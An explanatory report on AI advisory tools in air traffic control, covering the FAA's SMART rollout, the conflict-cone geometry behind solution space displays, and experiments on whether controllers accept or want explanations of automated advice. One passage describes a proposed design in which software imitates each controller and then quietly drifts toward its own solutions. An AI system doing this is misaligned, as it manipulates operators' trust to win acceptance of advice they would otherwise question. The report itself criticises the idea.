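On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress, including Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), asked the Transportation Department and the FAA to pause SMART. They wrote that they had seen no reports of safety evaluation or testing, and that several sources had told them frontline safety workers learned of the launch only days in advance, or not at all. They also cited research on automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on automated recommendations, especially when overworked.

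Many of the letter's questions concern the same gaps as the path of a recommendation does. The lawmakers asked:

- which AI models SMART uses, how the FAA checked their accuracy, and how they perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage;
- what training staff received before the launch;
- how much weight controllers and traffic managers should give a recommendation, and whether they can override one after local managers have accepted it;
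- whether anyone records which recommendations people accept or override, and evaluates them;
- who oversees the system, and how independent bodies can do so.

The lawmakers also asked whether the department had classified SMART as "high-impact" AI. The letter cites a White House budget office memorandum that puts AI used in traffic control systems in this category. High-impact AI requires testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, and enough training for operators. If the department had decided that SMART was not high-impact, the lawmakers wanted the written determination.

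The lawmakers requested answers by 19 October. Shepardson reports that on 13 October Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" in a television interview and stressed that controllers would always control the airspace. His department added that SMART does not actively manage aircraft in flight. The FAA's 10 November announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training, according to Pope and Ryan.

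Duffy's answer meets part of the concern. A poor SMART recommendation is much less dangerous than a wrong instruction to a pilot, because several people see the recommendation first, there is usually time to reverse it, and controllers and their conflict alerts can still prevent a collision. The answer is weaker on automation bias. A person with the authority to reject a recommendation will probably accept it if they cannot tell whether it is sound. Conflict alerts avoid much of this problem because controllers can check them against the radar within seconds, but nobody can check 200 streams of data that way.

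The timing of the expansion strengthens the lawmakers' case. They understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before extending it nationwide, and they asked what measures it would use to judge whether the evaluation had succeeded. The 90 days, counted from the launch, end on 20 December, but the FAA announced the nationwide expansion on day 50.

In a letter of 13 October, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. They raised the possibility that the system could "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026). Public descriptions of SMART do not identify the models it uses, so outsiders cannot judge how likely such errors are.

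On 13 November, three days after the FAA announced the expansion, a communications failure led to a ground stop that disrupted air travel over the following days. Government officials denied any link to SMART, and Air Space Intelligence said neither its products nor their integration with FAA systems caused the failure. Ortutay and Funk report no evidence to the contrary.

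## How can a display show which solutions are possible?

With a trial plan, a controller tests one change at a time. A display can also mark every heading and speed that would cause a conflict, so the controller sees all the safe options at once. If software proposes a solution, the controller can check it against this display without knowing how the software found it.

### Ecological interface design

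Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed this approach, called ecological interface design, around 1990 for people who run industrial plants. The "ecology" is the setting of the work, which for a controller means the airspace, the aircraft in it and the rules. Some of its limits are physical, such as an aircraft's minimum and maximum speeds and how sharply it can turn. Others are rules, such as the 5-nautical-mile separation minimum. Both apply whether a person or a program chooses the route, so a display of these limits suits any algorithm and stays useful if the algorithm fails and the controller has to take over.

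Designers find the limits that matter by describing the work at five levels, from its purpose down to physical objects. *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* (Berning, 2021) does this for rerouting an aircraft. The top level is the purpose, which is safe and efficient travel. The lower levels are principles such as separation, processes such as routing, the aircraft, waypoints and closed areas, and their positions and shapes. Each level shows how the one above it is achieved and why the one below it is needed. A radar screen mostly shows the lowest levels, and the controller works out the rest. An ecological display adds some of the relations in between, such as which headings would break the separation rule.

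Many support systems show only the solution that the software has chosen. *Ecological Approach to Pilot Situation Awareness*, a thesis on displays for pilots who keep their own separation, notes that pilots then have trouble judging whether the solution is valid or finding a safe alternative.

### Calculating the forbidden cone

Let r be the position of the other aircraft measured from one's own, and let v be the other aircraft's velocity minus one's own. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, the distance between them after time t is |r + vt|. The square of that distance is

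|r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|²

where r·v is the dot product: multiply the two east-west components, multiply the two north-south components, and add the results. The expression is smallest when

t = −(r·v) / |v|²

This is the time to the closest point of approach (CPA), and putting it back into |r + vt| gives the miss distance. A negative t means the aircraft are already moving apart.

Suppose one's own aircraft is at (0, 0), flying north at 480 knots. The other aircraft is 20 nautical miles east and 16 north, at (20, 16), flying west at 480 knots. Then r = (20, 16) and v = (−480, −480), so r·v is −17,280 and |v|² is 460,800. The aircraft reach CPA in 0.0375 hours, or 2.25 minutes. The other aircraft will then be 2 miles east and 2 miles south of one's own, or 2.8 miles away. This is less than the 5-mile minimum, so there is a conflict.

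That calculation tests a single heading and speed. To find every combination that fails, imagine the other aircraft standing still while one's own moves with the relative velocity, −v. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 miles around the other aircraft. If φ is the angle between one's own relative path and the direct line to the other aircraft, the path passes it at a distance of |r| sin φ. This is less than 5 miles whenever φ is smaller than

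arcsin(5 / |r|)

The forbidden directions therefore form a cone with this half-angle. Its point is at one's own aircraft, and its sides just touch the circle.

In the example, the aircraft are 25.6 miles apart, which gives the cone a half-angle of 11.3°. The other aircraft lies 51.3° clockwise from north, so the cone runs from about 40.1° to 62.6°. The relative path of one's own aircraft points to 45°, which is inside the cone.

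Changing speed alone will not resolve the conflict. Flying north, the aircraft would have to go slower than about 249 knots or faster than about 570. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) simulated cruising aircraft at Mach 0.71 to 0.83, or roughly 410 to 480 knots at that height. A moderate reduction to 400 knots would make the conflict worse, since the two aircraft would pass half a mile apart.

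A turn works much better. Because both aircraft fly at the same speed, turning one of them by some angle shifts the relative path by half that angle. A turn of about 10° to the left moves the path to 40°, just outside the cone, and puts the turning aircraft further ahead of the other. To pass behind, it must turn right by about 35°. If the controller waits a minute, the aircraft will be only 14.4 miles apart and the cone will be wider, so the turn would have to be about 18° left or 63° right.

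### The solution space diagram

The cone applies to relative velocity, but controllers give pilots actual headings and speeds, so the software shifts the cone by the other aircraft's velocity. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) calls the result a "velocity obstacle", a concept from robotics. Any velocity outside the shifted cone avoids that aircraft.

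The solution space diagram draws these obstacles around a selected aircraft on the radar screen. An arrow shows the aircraft's present velocity. Its direction gives the heading and its length gives the speed. Two circles mark the aircraft's lowest and highest speeds, and each nearby aircraft adds a triangle of forbidden velocities to the ring between the circles. In the example, the triangle covers headings from 10° left to 35° right at 480 knots, and the arrow ends inside it. A proposed turn of 5° left would leave the arrow in the triangle, so the controller could reject it immediately. A turn of 15° left would move the arrow into clear space.

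Zou and colleagues describe other displays that show similar limits on the map. The Highly Interactive Problem Solver marks where a conflict would occur if the aircraft changed heading. The Travel Space Representation marks the points through which the aircraft could detour and still return to its route without a conflict.

In March 2024, controllers at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre began using a display of this kind, the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display (LORD). Zou and colleagues trace it to the same concept as the solution space diagram. According to TU Delft (2024), whose researchers supplied the basis for the tool, the controllers' previous software identified possible conflicts but offered no solutions. The centre handles up to 5,500 flights a day, so its use of LORD is good evidence that controllers can work with such a display in busy airspace. It is weaker evidence of a benefit,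 because the university gives no figures for safety, workload or delay. The European MAHALO project also used the solution space diagram in its trials of automated advice.

The diagram can only be as accurate as the data behind it. Suppose the other aircraft in the example is really 2 miles further along its track than the software has recorded. A turn of 15° left would still appear safe, with a predicted miss distance of 6.1 miles, but the aircraft would pass 4.5 miles apart. A controller who relied on the clear space alone would not notice the error, so controllers still need to compare the display with the radar.

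### Robust solutions and barely feasible ones

The distance from the tip of the arrow to the nearest triangle roughly shows how much can go wrong before the aircraft are in conflict. The table shows three turns that avoid the conflict if the other aircraft flies at 480 knots, and what would happen after each turn if it flew at 490 knots instead.

| Turn | Miss distance as predicted | Miss distance if the other aircraft is 10 knots faster |
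|---|---|---|
| 10° left | 5.0 nautical miles | 4.7 nautical miles |
| 15° left | 6.1 nautical miles | 5.8 nautical miles |
| 40° right | 6.0 nautical miles | 6.2 nautical miles |

The first turn puts the arrow almost on the edge of the triangle, so a small error is enough to break the separation rule. The other two turns leave a margin. The diagram shows this difference, but someone still has to recognise that putting the arrow in clear space near an edge is a poor choice.

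*Ecological interface design* (Klomp, Borst and Mulder, 2014) raises the concern that such a display could reduce the traffic's ability to absorb ordinary variation, and develops a measure of robustness that a display could show to controllers. *Solution Space Concept for Trajectory-Based Air Traffic Control* (Klomp, 2023) describes experiments in which people with different amounts of expertise controlled simulated traffic. Novices often chose solutions close to the border between safe and unsafe. Experts mostly made their own plan first and used the display to check it. They kept larger margins but trusted the display less, probably because it marked solutions as safe that they would have considered too tight.

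To fix this, Klomp drew wider buffers around other traffic and marked inefficient detours. In a second experiment with these additions, novices' solutions became as robust as those of the experts in the first. Other differences between the two experiments may have contributed, but the additions addressed exactly what the novices had got wrong. However, a buffer hides legal solutions that a controller might need in crowded airspace. Drawing the buffer in a different colour from the true minimum, as some versions of the Travel Space Representation do, keeps both visible.

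A third experiment added a display of possible speed changes. People's strategies and their efficiency varied greatly, and Klomp concludes that these displays do not replace the knowledge that comes from long training and experience.

### Why did the software choose this solution?

In the example, turns of 15° left and 40° right both lie in clear space. If software proposes the left turn, the controller can use the diagram to confirm that the turn is clear, but not to find out why the software proposed it. The software may have been optimizing for the shortest route or the largest margin, or it may never have evaluated the right turn.

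Berning tried to fill this gap by adding an algorithm's limits to the Travel Space Representation. The algorithm reroutes an aircraft through one intermediate point. It divides the airspace into square cells and samples the positions that the aircraft could reach at certain times, for example at every 5° of heading. It then discards cells that would bring the aircraft too close to traffic or delay it too much, and picks the remaining cell that gives the shortest path or the largest separation, depending on a setting. The algorithm can therefore pass over a safe point for reasons unrelated to the airspace, such as the point falling between two sampled headings.

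Ten students and staff at Delft, none of them working controllers, studied still pictures of a conflict and the algorithm's proposed route. At first they saw only the route and the ordinary display of safe and unsafe points. Berning then added information in three steps, in one of two orders:

- Top-down, the participants first saw the feasible cells, shaded by how good the algorithm considered them, then the cells it had rejected, and finally its grid, time steps and heading limits.
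- Bottom-up, they saw the grid and limits first, then the rejected cells, and the shaded feasible cells last.

Every participant worked through five scenarios in each order. At each step they answered the same multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. The questions covered what the algorithm planned, which strategy it was using, why it had not considered a certain point, and which settings would have to change to make another point feasible.

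Everyone could identify the plan from the start. On the other three questions, accuracy and confidence rose significantly as the display revealed more. After the first step, people who saw the top-down version were better at identifying the strategy, and almost all of them got it right. People who saw the bottom-up version were better at predicting the effect of the settings. Neither version was better for explaining why the algorithm had not considered a point.

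These results show that people can learn an algorithm's reasons from a picture, but they probably overstate the effect of the extra information. Participants always moved from less information to more and saw the same question about the same conflict four times, so some of the improvement could have come from having longer to think. The questions were also about the settings that the later steps revealed. Berning doubts that controllers need to predict the effect of changing an algorithm's settings. Knowing its strategy seems more useful in daily work, because a controller who wants a larger margin can then see why the software keeps proposing solutions with small margins.

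### Clutter and training

Each added explanation takes up screen space the controller also needs for watching traffic. Berning's participants found the fullest version could be overwhelming, and most thought the top-down order would suit live operations better because it showed the information needed for a decision first. They also focused so much on the algorithm that they did not take in the whole traffic situation, although Berning did not measure this formally. A controller who did the same might understand one proposed route very well and miss a conflict elsewhere.

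One remedy is to show details only on request. In the experiment, pointing at a rejected cell highlighted the aircraft or closed area that blocked it. This helps when the picture is still and the viewer has up to seven and a half minutes to study it. In live traffic, the aircraft keep moving, the proposed route may change, and the controller may have only seconds to request details.

Both groups in the experiment also finished faster with whichever order they used second, which suggests that they were still learning. A controller would have far more practice, so might need less explanation. Training also has to cover how the display works, since a triangle of forbidden velocities means little to someone who has never seen how the cone produces it.

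### A route planner built from the same limits

Instead of explaining an algorithm after the fact, designers can build it from limits that the controller already sees. Zou and colleagues did this with their solution space path planner, which searches for a route across a sector:

1. From the aircraft's position, the planner marks the grid points that it could fly to next. In the main tests, it could turn by no more than 60°, had to fly at least 10 nautical miles between waypoints, and could lose no more than five minutes in total.
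2. The planner removes points that lie behind closed airspace or behind a zone where the aircraft would conflict with other traffic.
3. For each remaining point, it adds the flying time so far to the time for a straight flight from there to the exit. It continues from the point with the lowest total.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches the exit.

A controller can view the branches the planner explored and the zones that blocked other branches, and can point at a zone to see which aircraft caused it. The basic planner chooses the route that causes the least delay, so its choice is also fairly easy to explain.

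Zou and colleagues tested the planner on simulated traffic in a Maastricht sector above the Netherlands. In the hardest case, 20 aircraft entered at the same time and altitude, and the planner gave them routes one after another. The researchers ran 50 such scenarios, each with and without a no-fly zone in the middle. The version they consider most promising found a conflict-free route for 98.95% of the aircraft, with an average delay of 15 seconds. With only one turning point allowed instead of five, it succeeded for 91.25%. It needed about 3 milliseconds per aircraft, well within the researchers' target of 100 milliseconds, which was meant to let controllers try out changes without waiting.

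The planner still failed for 21 of the 2,000 aircraft. A controller who receives no route should not conclude that the aircraft is trapped, because the planner can miss a route that exists. To save time, this version keeps only one way of arriving at each grid point, although arriving on a different heading might allow a turn that the planner ruled out. A slower version that keeps more ways of arriving succeeded for 99.20% of the aircraft, but took about 91 milliseconds.

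Zou and colleagues also let the user choose between a short route and a wide margin. In this version the planner minimises

w × (delay / maximum delay) + (1 − w) × (minimum separation / actual separation)

Only delay counts when w is 1, and only separation counts when w is 0, so controllers can use w to tell the software directly how to balance the two. With 20 aircraft, lowering w from 1 to 0.2 raised the average separation from 39.2 to 41.1 nautical miles and the average delay from about 13 to 74 seconds. The average separation covers the closest approach of every pair of aircraft, including many that were never near each other, so it does not show how much the closest encounters improved.

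The planner works at a single height and constant speed, and it ignores the time an aircraft needs to turn. The researchers suggest adding a buffer to the minimum separation to allow for the resulting errors. They have not yet tested the planner with controllers, so it is unknown whether seeing the search helps people understand a route or notice a bad one.

The planning order can also affect the result, because the planner treats routes it has already assigned as fixed. In one version, the success rate typically differed by 15 percentage points between the best and worst of 50 random orders. A controller looking at the last aircraft's options might correctly see that it needs a long detour but not realise that a small turn by an earlier aircraft would have made the detour unnecessary.

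## Do controllers want explanations, and do explanations make them accept automated advice?

Controllers are more willing to accept automated advice when it resembles what they would have done. Researchers have mostly failed to show that explaining the advice has the same effect, and many experienced controllers prefer not to see an explanation while handling traffic. They are more interested in reasons during training or when they have to write a report. Very few of the experiments tested whether controllers would catch bad advice, which matters more for safety than whether they accept good advice.

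### Advice copied from the controller's own solutions

Software that always looks for the shortest route will sometimes propose a turn that a controller would not have chosen. Carl Westin and his colleagues suspected that such mismatches were one reason controllers had resisted earlier advisory tools. They call the match between an automated solution and a particular controller's way of solving the same problem "strategic conformance". Nobody could guarantee that software would imitate an individual controller, so the researchers recorded controllers' solutions and later presented replays of them as automated advice.

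*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the first experiment, with 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees. The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations, with a version of the solution space diagram on their screens. The researchers rotated each scenario and renamed its waypoints, so each controller saw the same conflict several times without recognising it.

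After two weeks of analysis, the controllers returned and received advice on the same conflicts. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution. The other half was a colleague's solution, which also worked but used a different aircraft, type of change or direction. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory, and they said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

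| Condition | Advice accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's different solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| Busy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| Light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

Matching the advice to the controller raised acceptance by about 18 percentage points, and so did busier traffic. Nothing suggests that the advice was better when traffic was busy. Westin thinks that controllers under time pressure may not have fully evaluated the advice, in which case some of the acceptance was due to haste.

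### Why did controllers reject their own solutions?

The controllers rejected 25% (64 of 256) of the advisories that repeated their own solutions. They might have been biased against automation or against advice from anyone, or they might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next. In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined these possible reasons with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

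All 14 controllers resolved the same right-angle conflict by hand four times. Their consistency depended on what the researchers measured. Eleven clearly preferred turning an aircraft either behind or in front of the other one, but only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. A controller may therefore care a good deal about passing behind and very little about which aircraft turns, so replaying one exact solution can miss the preference that matters to them.

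To test for bias, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and the rest from automation. The controllers rejected only one of 20 advisories, which was too few to compare the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the advice attributed to a human as slightly safer, although the solutions were identical.

The 25% remains unexplained. Westin and colleagues suggest that the Irish controllers may have been inconsistent, or that the first experiment may have used the wrong definition of a match. Westin's response times give some support to the second explanation. Controllers took longer to reject a colleague's solution (7.2 seconds) than their own (6.0 seconds), although he had expected them to dismiss a colleague's quickly because it was so unlike their own. Some of the "own" solutions may therefore have been poor matches.

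### Do clearer displays raise acceptance?

The nine Swedish trainees also compared two versions of the solution space diagram. One showed the safe headings at the aircraft's present speed, and the other showed the full range of speeds and headings. The trainees found the reasoning behind a solution much easier to understand with the full version, but they accepted the same share of advice with both. Overall, they accepted 26 of 36 advisories.

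Both versions showed the limits on the aircraft and left the trainees to work out why the software had chosen one solution over another. An experiment published in 2019 came closer to testing the effect of explaining that choice. Its 16 participants used an automated tool that gave advice on conflicts. One group saw the variables the tool used in its reasoning, and the other had a display from which they could infer them. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in acceptance, workload or frustration.

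The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Extra information might also do harm. The group that saw the variables received more short-term collision alerts, but the tool was also active for longer in that group, so the cause is unclear. Both groups could preview the tool's solution next to their own, but neither made full use of this.

### Personal advice and three levels of explanation

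The European MAHALO project varied conformance and explanation together. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports that 34 controllers took part. The researchers excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 32 in the analysis (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden). Later design guidelines by Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give 35 participants in the abstract and 36 in the text, but refer readers to the earlier paper for the results.

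Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they received three kinds of advice:

- Personal advice followed the controller's own habits. The researchers had hoped to train a separate model for each person, but they had too little data and worked out each controller's pattern from six repetitions of a conflict.
- Group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions, 720 of them for the Italian trial and 1,296 for the Swedish one.
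- Optimised advice came from software that learned to keep aircraft separated with small detours and ignored what controllers preferred.

The display also had three levels. The simplest showed only a line for the proposed heading, the second added the solution space diagram, and the third added text that explained the solution and gave its target miss distance. Every controller saw all nine combinations for each of two conflicts. They could accept or change the advice, and in Sweden they could also reject it.

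The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure, and where there was a tendency, responses were less favourable with more explanation. The effect of personal advice varied between conflicts.

| Trial | Advice with the highest agreement ratings |
|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised |
| Italy, second conflict | Depended on the level of explanation |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised |
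| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group |

In the first Italian conflict, controllers also rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the advice the researchers had designed to be personal. The Italian result is therefore consistent with the idea that controllers like advice resembling their own solutions, and it shows how hard it is to produce such advice from six examples. However, controllers rated agreement and similarity at the same time, and someone who likes a solution may be inclined to call it similar.

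Much of the variation seems to depend on how close the separation in the advice was to the margin controllers usually keep. The optimised advice aimed for a miss distance of 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. When the researchers split the controllers into two groups by how close their usual margin was to that distance, the closer group mostly responded better to the advice. The difference was large for the second Italian conflict with the fullest explanation, where half of the closer group left the miss distance exactly as proposed, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

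This part of the analysis needs some caution. Seven measures, three displays and four conflicts make 84 possible comparisons between the two groups. Eleven were significant, but chance alone would produce about four, and one of the eleven showed a difference in the opposite direction to the other ten.

Still, the proposed mechanism is sensible. A controller who sees only a heading may accept it. If the text adds that the heading is meant to keep aircraft 6.6 miles apart, a controller who normally keeps them nine miles apart can see the difference and change the heading. Westin and colleagues conclude that designers should use explanations to help controllers judge whether a solution suits the situation, and should not expect them to increase acceptance.

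### What experienced controllers prefer under time pressure

Researchers in another European project, ARTIMATION, tried to explain a genetic algorithm. Software of this kind starts with many sets of possible routes. It scores each set by how long any conflicts last, how long the routes are and how many instructions the controller would have to give. It then keeps mostly the best sets, combines and varies them, and scores them again. The researchers presented the result in three ways:

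- The solution-only display showed the proposed routes, the smallest distance between the aircraft and the instructions in order.
- The heat map added the routes the algorithm had explored, with green for safe areas and red for conflicts.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step. It could also include a less efficient alternative, and it showed what would have to happen if the controller waited.

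In a pilot study reported in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022), eight of nine experts preferred to see only the solution, mainly because they could decide faster. One remarked that controllers "have one second to understand the proposal by a tool". The experts still gave slightly higher trust ratings to the heat map (3.22 out of 5) and the storyboard (3.11) than to the plain solution (2.89), which the researchers took as a sign that explanations increase trust. Nine people are too few to establish a difference of a third of a point, and the larger study did not replicate it.

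That study, reported by Hurter, Degas and colleagues in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, had 21 participants: eleven experts, mostly instructors, and ten students about to leave their training centre. The participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and spent 30 to 60 seconds studying a proposal. Then they drew the solution they would use and answered questions about the display.

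All 11 experts preferred the solution-only display. Six students did too, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. Participants rated the solution-only display as easier to understand than the storyboard, even though it gave no reasons for the solution. The rating combined how easy the solution was to follow with whether participants felt they knew why the software had generated it, and a display with less to read has an advantage on ease of following.

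The participants had at least half a minute for each proposal and no other traffic to handle, so their remarks about time pressure reflect their experience of the job more than the experiment itself. The explanations might also have done better with a cleaner design. The heat map covered information on the radar screen, and parts of it were red, which controllers associate with a need for immediate action.

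Students and experts used the advice differently. Experts compared it with their own solution, which they assumed was better until proven otherwise. Students gave the two solutions equal weight, trusted the advice more, and more often said that a proposal different from their own made them doubt themselves. Many participants thought explanations would be valuable in training, where there is time to discuss why solutions differ. Two controllers warned against introducing them too early, because trainees might copy the software's strategy before developing their own.

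### When is there time for a reason?

People who plan traffic a day ahead should welcome explanations if time pressure were the only obstacle. The TAPAS project tested this by comparing them with controllers. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes two three-day simulations with Spanish operational staff.

The planners used software that delays flights to keep sectors from becoming overloaded. At each ten-minute step of a simulated day, it decides whether to delay each flight by up to ten more minutes. A second model imitates these decisions with a decision tree, and a display uses the tree to show the factors for and against each decision.

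The planners thought the explanations were appropriate but far too detailed. They said they would not need to know how the solution had developed at each step, except perhaps for training or for certifying the system. Even with a day to review a plan, they cared more about its consequences than the reasoning behind it. They asked for the effect on each sector, with totals such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected. They also pointed out that they already rely on a EUROCONTROL algorithm that assigns delays without explaining them, because it solves the problem.

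The software predicted conflicts for the controllers ten minutes ahead. A table listed the aircraft involved, the time of the conflict, the predicted separation and a ranked set of possible instructions. The researchers left out any explanation of how the algorithm worked. The controllers said they understood the proposals quickly and had enough information. They wanted one solution by default, with the option to look for others, and they wanted to know when the aircraft should return to its planned route. They found the tool more useful after the researchers moved it from a second screen into the radar display.

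The controllers did not always agree with the advice, but tended to accept it if it solved the conflict. Valle and colleagues conclude that trust comes mainly from seeing the system work well over time, and that an explanation adds little during live control. They relied on observation, questionnaires and discussion, and do not report how many controllers took part. They also did not compare the tool with a version that gave explanations, so the controllers were judging an explanation they had not seen.

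### When do controllers ask for reasons?

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed controllers from four countries what they would want an explanation for. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system had proposed turning one aircraft and changing the height of another. The researchers then asked whether each of 11 goals a controller might have would call for an explanation.

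| Goal | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Documenting the decision in a report | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the AI system | 6 of 8 |
| Finding out why two similar conflicts led to different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the advice | About half |
| Following advice they already agree with | None by default; 1 on request |

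When the controllers ranked the same goals by importance, they put checking that the advice was safe first and reports and talks with supervisors last, although with eight people the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. The controllers therefore most clearly wanted explanations for work they regard as administrative.

Two controllers liked the idea that, when a report needs an explanation, the system "could write it in a way that protects me". But a justification written afterwards may have little to do with why the controller accepted the advice, so an investigator would learn more from a record of what the system displayed at the time.

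The MAHALO guidelines recommend explanations most strongly when the controller disagrees with the software's advice, yet only about half of these controllers wanted one then. Some said they would reject the advice and follow their own plan. Others thought an explanation could change their minds, since the system might have detected something they had missed. Five of the eight saw no use for explanations when they doubted the system itself, and one reason was that they would doubt the explanation too.

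These are predictions about an imaginary system, and people don't always know in advance what will help them. The controllers' practical suggestions are more consistent. During live traffic, they wanted a few keywords they could switch on and off, or a "Why?" button to highlight the relevant aircraft. They wanted fuller explanations when reviewing the radar recording afterwards.

### Showing the intention first

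A "Why?" button is useful only if the software can give a true answer. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe a program that could probably do so. Agent Mallard is meant for future airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, GPS-guided lanes. It works as follows:

1. It gives every aircraft an efficient plan, as if there were no conflicts.
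2. It simulates the next hour of traffic under different winds and pilot response times. It also checks what would happen if radio contact failed for 15 minutes.
3. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by the two aircraft's vertical movements, headings and speeds.
4. It tries standard manoeuvres for that type of conflict in order of priority. Each time, it changes only the part of the plan that caused the problem and simulates the whole sector again.
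5. If a manoeuvre causes a new conflict, it tries to resolve that one too, up to a limit of three manoeuvres in a row. If that fails, it goes back and tries the next option. It accepts the first plan that keeps all the aircraft apart.

Every instruction in the plan has a condition that triggers it and another that shows it is complete. For two aircraft approaching head-on, the plan might be to move both to parallel lanes, keep them there until they have passed each other, and then return them to their routes.

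A display could show that intention by default and give the reasoning only to controllers who request it. The reasoning would include the predicted conflict, its type and any manoeuvres that had failed in simulation. Such a display would give controllers the information they asked for in the TAPAS trials, including when the aircraft will return to its route. Kent and colleagues have not yet tested such a display with controllers or fully evaluated their program. They report that its reasoning appeared to match that of British controllers in preliminary walkthroughs, and that it resolved simplified conflicts in early simulations.

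Fennedy and colleagues note that people usually want to know why a system chose one option over another, especially when they had the other option in mind. Mallard could not always give a useful answer. If Mallard tried the controller's preferred manoeuvre and found it unsafe, the display could show which aircraft was in the way. But Mallard stops searching at the first safe plan, so it may never have tried that manoeuvre. The only explanation would then be that a safe option came earlier in the list. Letting the controller simulate the preferred manoeuvre immediately would help more.

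### Would controllers reject bad advice?

Acceptance is a poor measure of whether people rely on a system correctly. Suppose software gives 100 pieces of advice, 90 sound and 10 unsafe, and controllers use it with two different displays.

| Hypothetical result | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice accepted | 81 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Unsafe advice accepted | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total accepted | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

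An experiment that recorded only acceptance would show no difference between these displays, although the second is far safer. An explanation that helps controllers recognise bad advice could even lower total acceptance.

Most of the studies could not have detected such a benefit. Westin's first experiment and its Swedish follow-up used only workable solutions, and the researchers told the controllers the advice would always solve the conflict. One Swedish participant said they had no reason to distrust it, and two agreed that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The MAHALO researchers do not describe giving any deliberately wrong advice. In ARTIMATION, participants reported whether they agreed with a proposal, but the researchers did not measure whether those judgments were correct. Fennedy and colleagues asked about a hypothetical case.

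TAPAS is a partial exception. In some runs, the software carried out its own solutions while the controller monitored it, and the researchers made it malfunction. The controllers noticed every time, took over and resolved the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues had expected this from well-trained controllers who still resolve conflicts by hand every day, but the controllers worried that they would lose the skill after years of monitoring. It is also easier to notice that software has broken down than that one plausible piece of advice is wrong, and the researchers did not test whether explanations made a difference. Metzger and Parasuraman's findings are less reassuring, because their controllers did worse with an imperfect aid than without one.

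The MAHALO guidelines conclude that explanations are unnecessary as long as the system "is doing the right thing". This may be true, but a controller cannot know in advance which advice is right. In the experiments, controllers found explanations slow and distracting and accepted good advice without them. These results support hiding explanations by default, but not removing them from the system. Justifying removal would require a trial in which some of the advice is unsafe, traffic is heavy, and only some of the controllers can see the reasons.

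### Should advice be personal?

Cocchioni and colleagues argue that personalised advice makes a system more acceptable and easier to work with. Controllers respond to it faster and need less explanation because they can see at once why the solution makes sense. There is often no single best solution to a conflict, so a controller who likes wide margins and one who likes short detours can both be right. Forcing one style on both leads them to dispute the software's advice when they don't have time to.

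The strongest objection to personalized advice is that controllers can trust it more than they should. Westin himself warns that matching a person's style can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs. Software that imitates a controller may also repeat the controller's mistakes, and the controller could take its familiar advice for an independent second opinion.

Personalized advice may also make teamwork harder. Controllers work in pairs and hand traffic over to each other, so they need to predict what a colleague will do. Training is meant to make their methods more alike, and software that reinforced individual habits would work against that. The 36 practice conflicts per controller in MAHALO were also too few to train individual models, and many controllers varied in which aircraft they turned and in which direction.

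In 2015 Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggested a compromise for introducing new tools. The software would imitate each controller closely at first and gradually move towards better solutions as the controller came to trust it. This might ease the introduction, but it would use the trust gained by agreeing with controllers to get them to accept advice they would once have questioned. If designers do this at all, controllers should at least know when the software stops imitating them.

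Personalising only one setting avoids much of the trouble. The MAHALO researchers suggest target separation, because it seemed to explain more of the controllers' reactions than anything else they examined. A controller could ask for eight miles instead of six, and the software would look for the most efficient solution with that margin. The software would need little data about the controller's habits, and a colleague taking over the sector could read the setting from the screen.

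## What is left for people to decide when there are too many drones to steer?

When a controller sets only the target separation between aircraft, the software works out the turn. A supervisor of heavy drone traffic would have to make most decisions this way, setting goals, limits and rules for many drones at once. Jonas Lundberg's research group at Linköping University has tried to identify those decisions and what people would need to see to make them.

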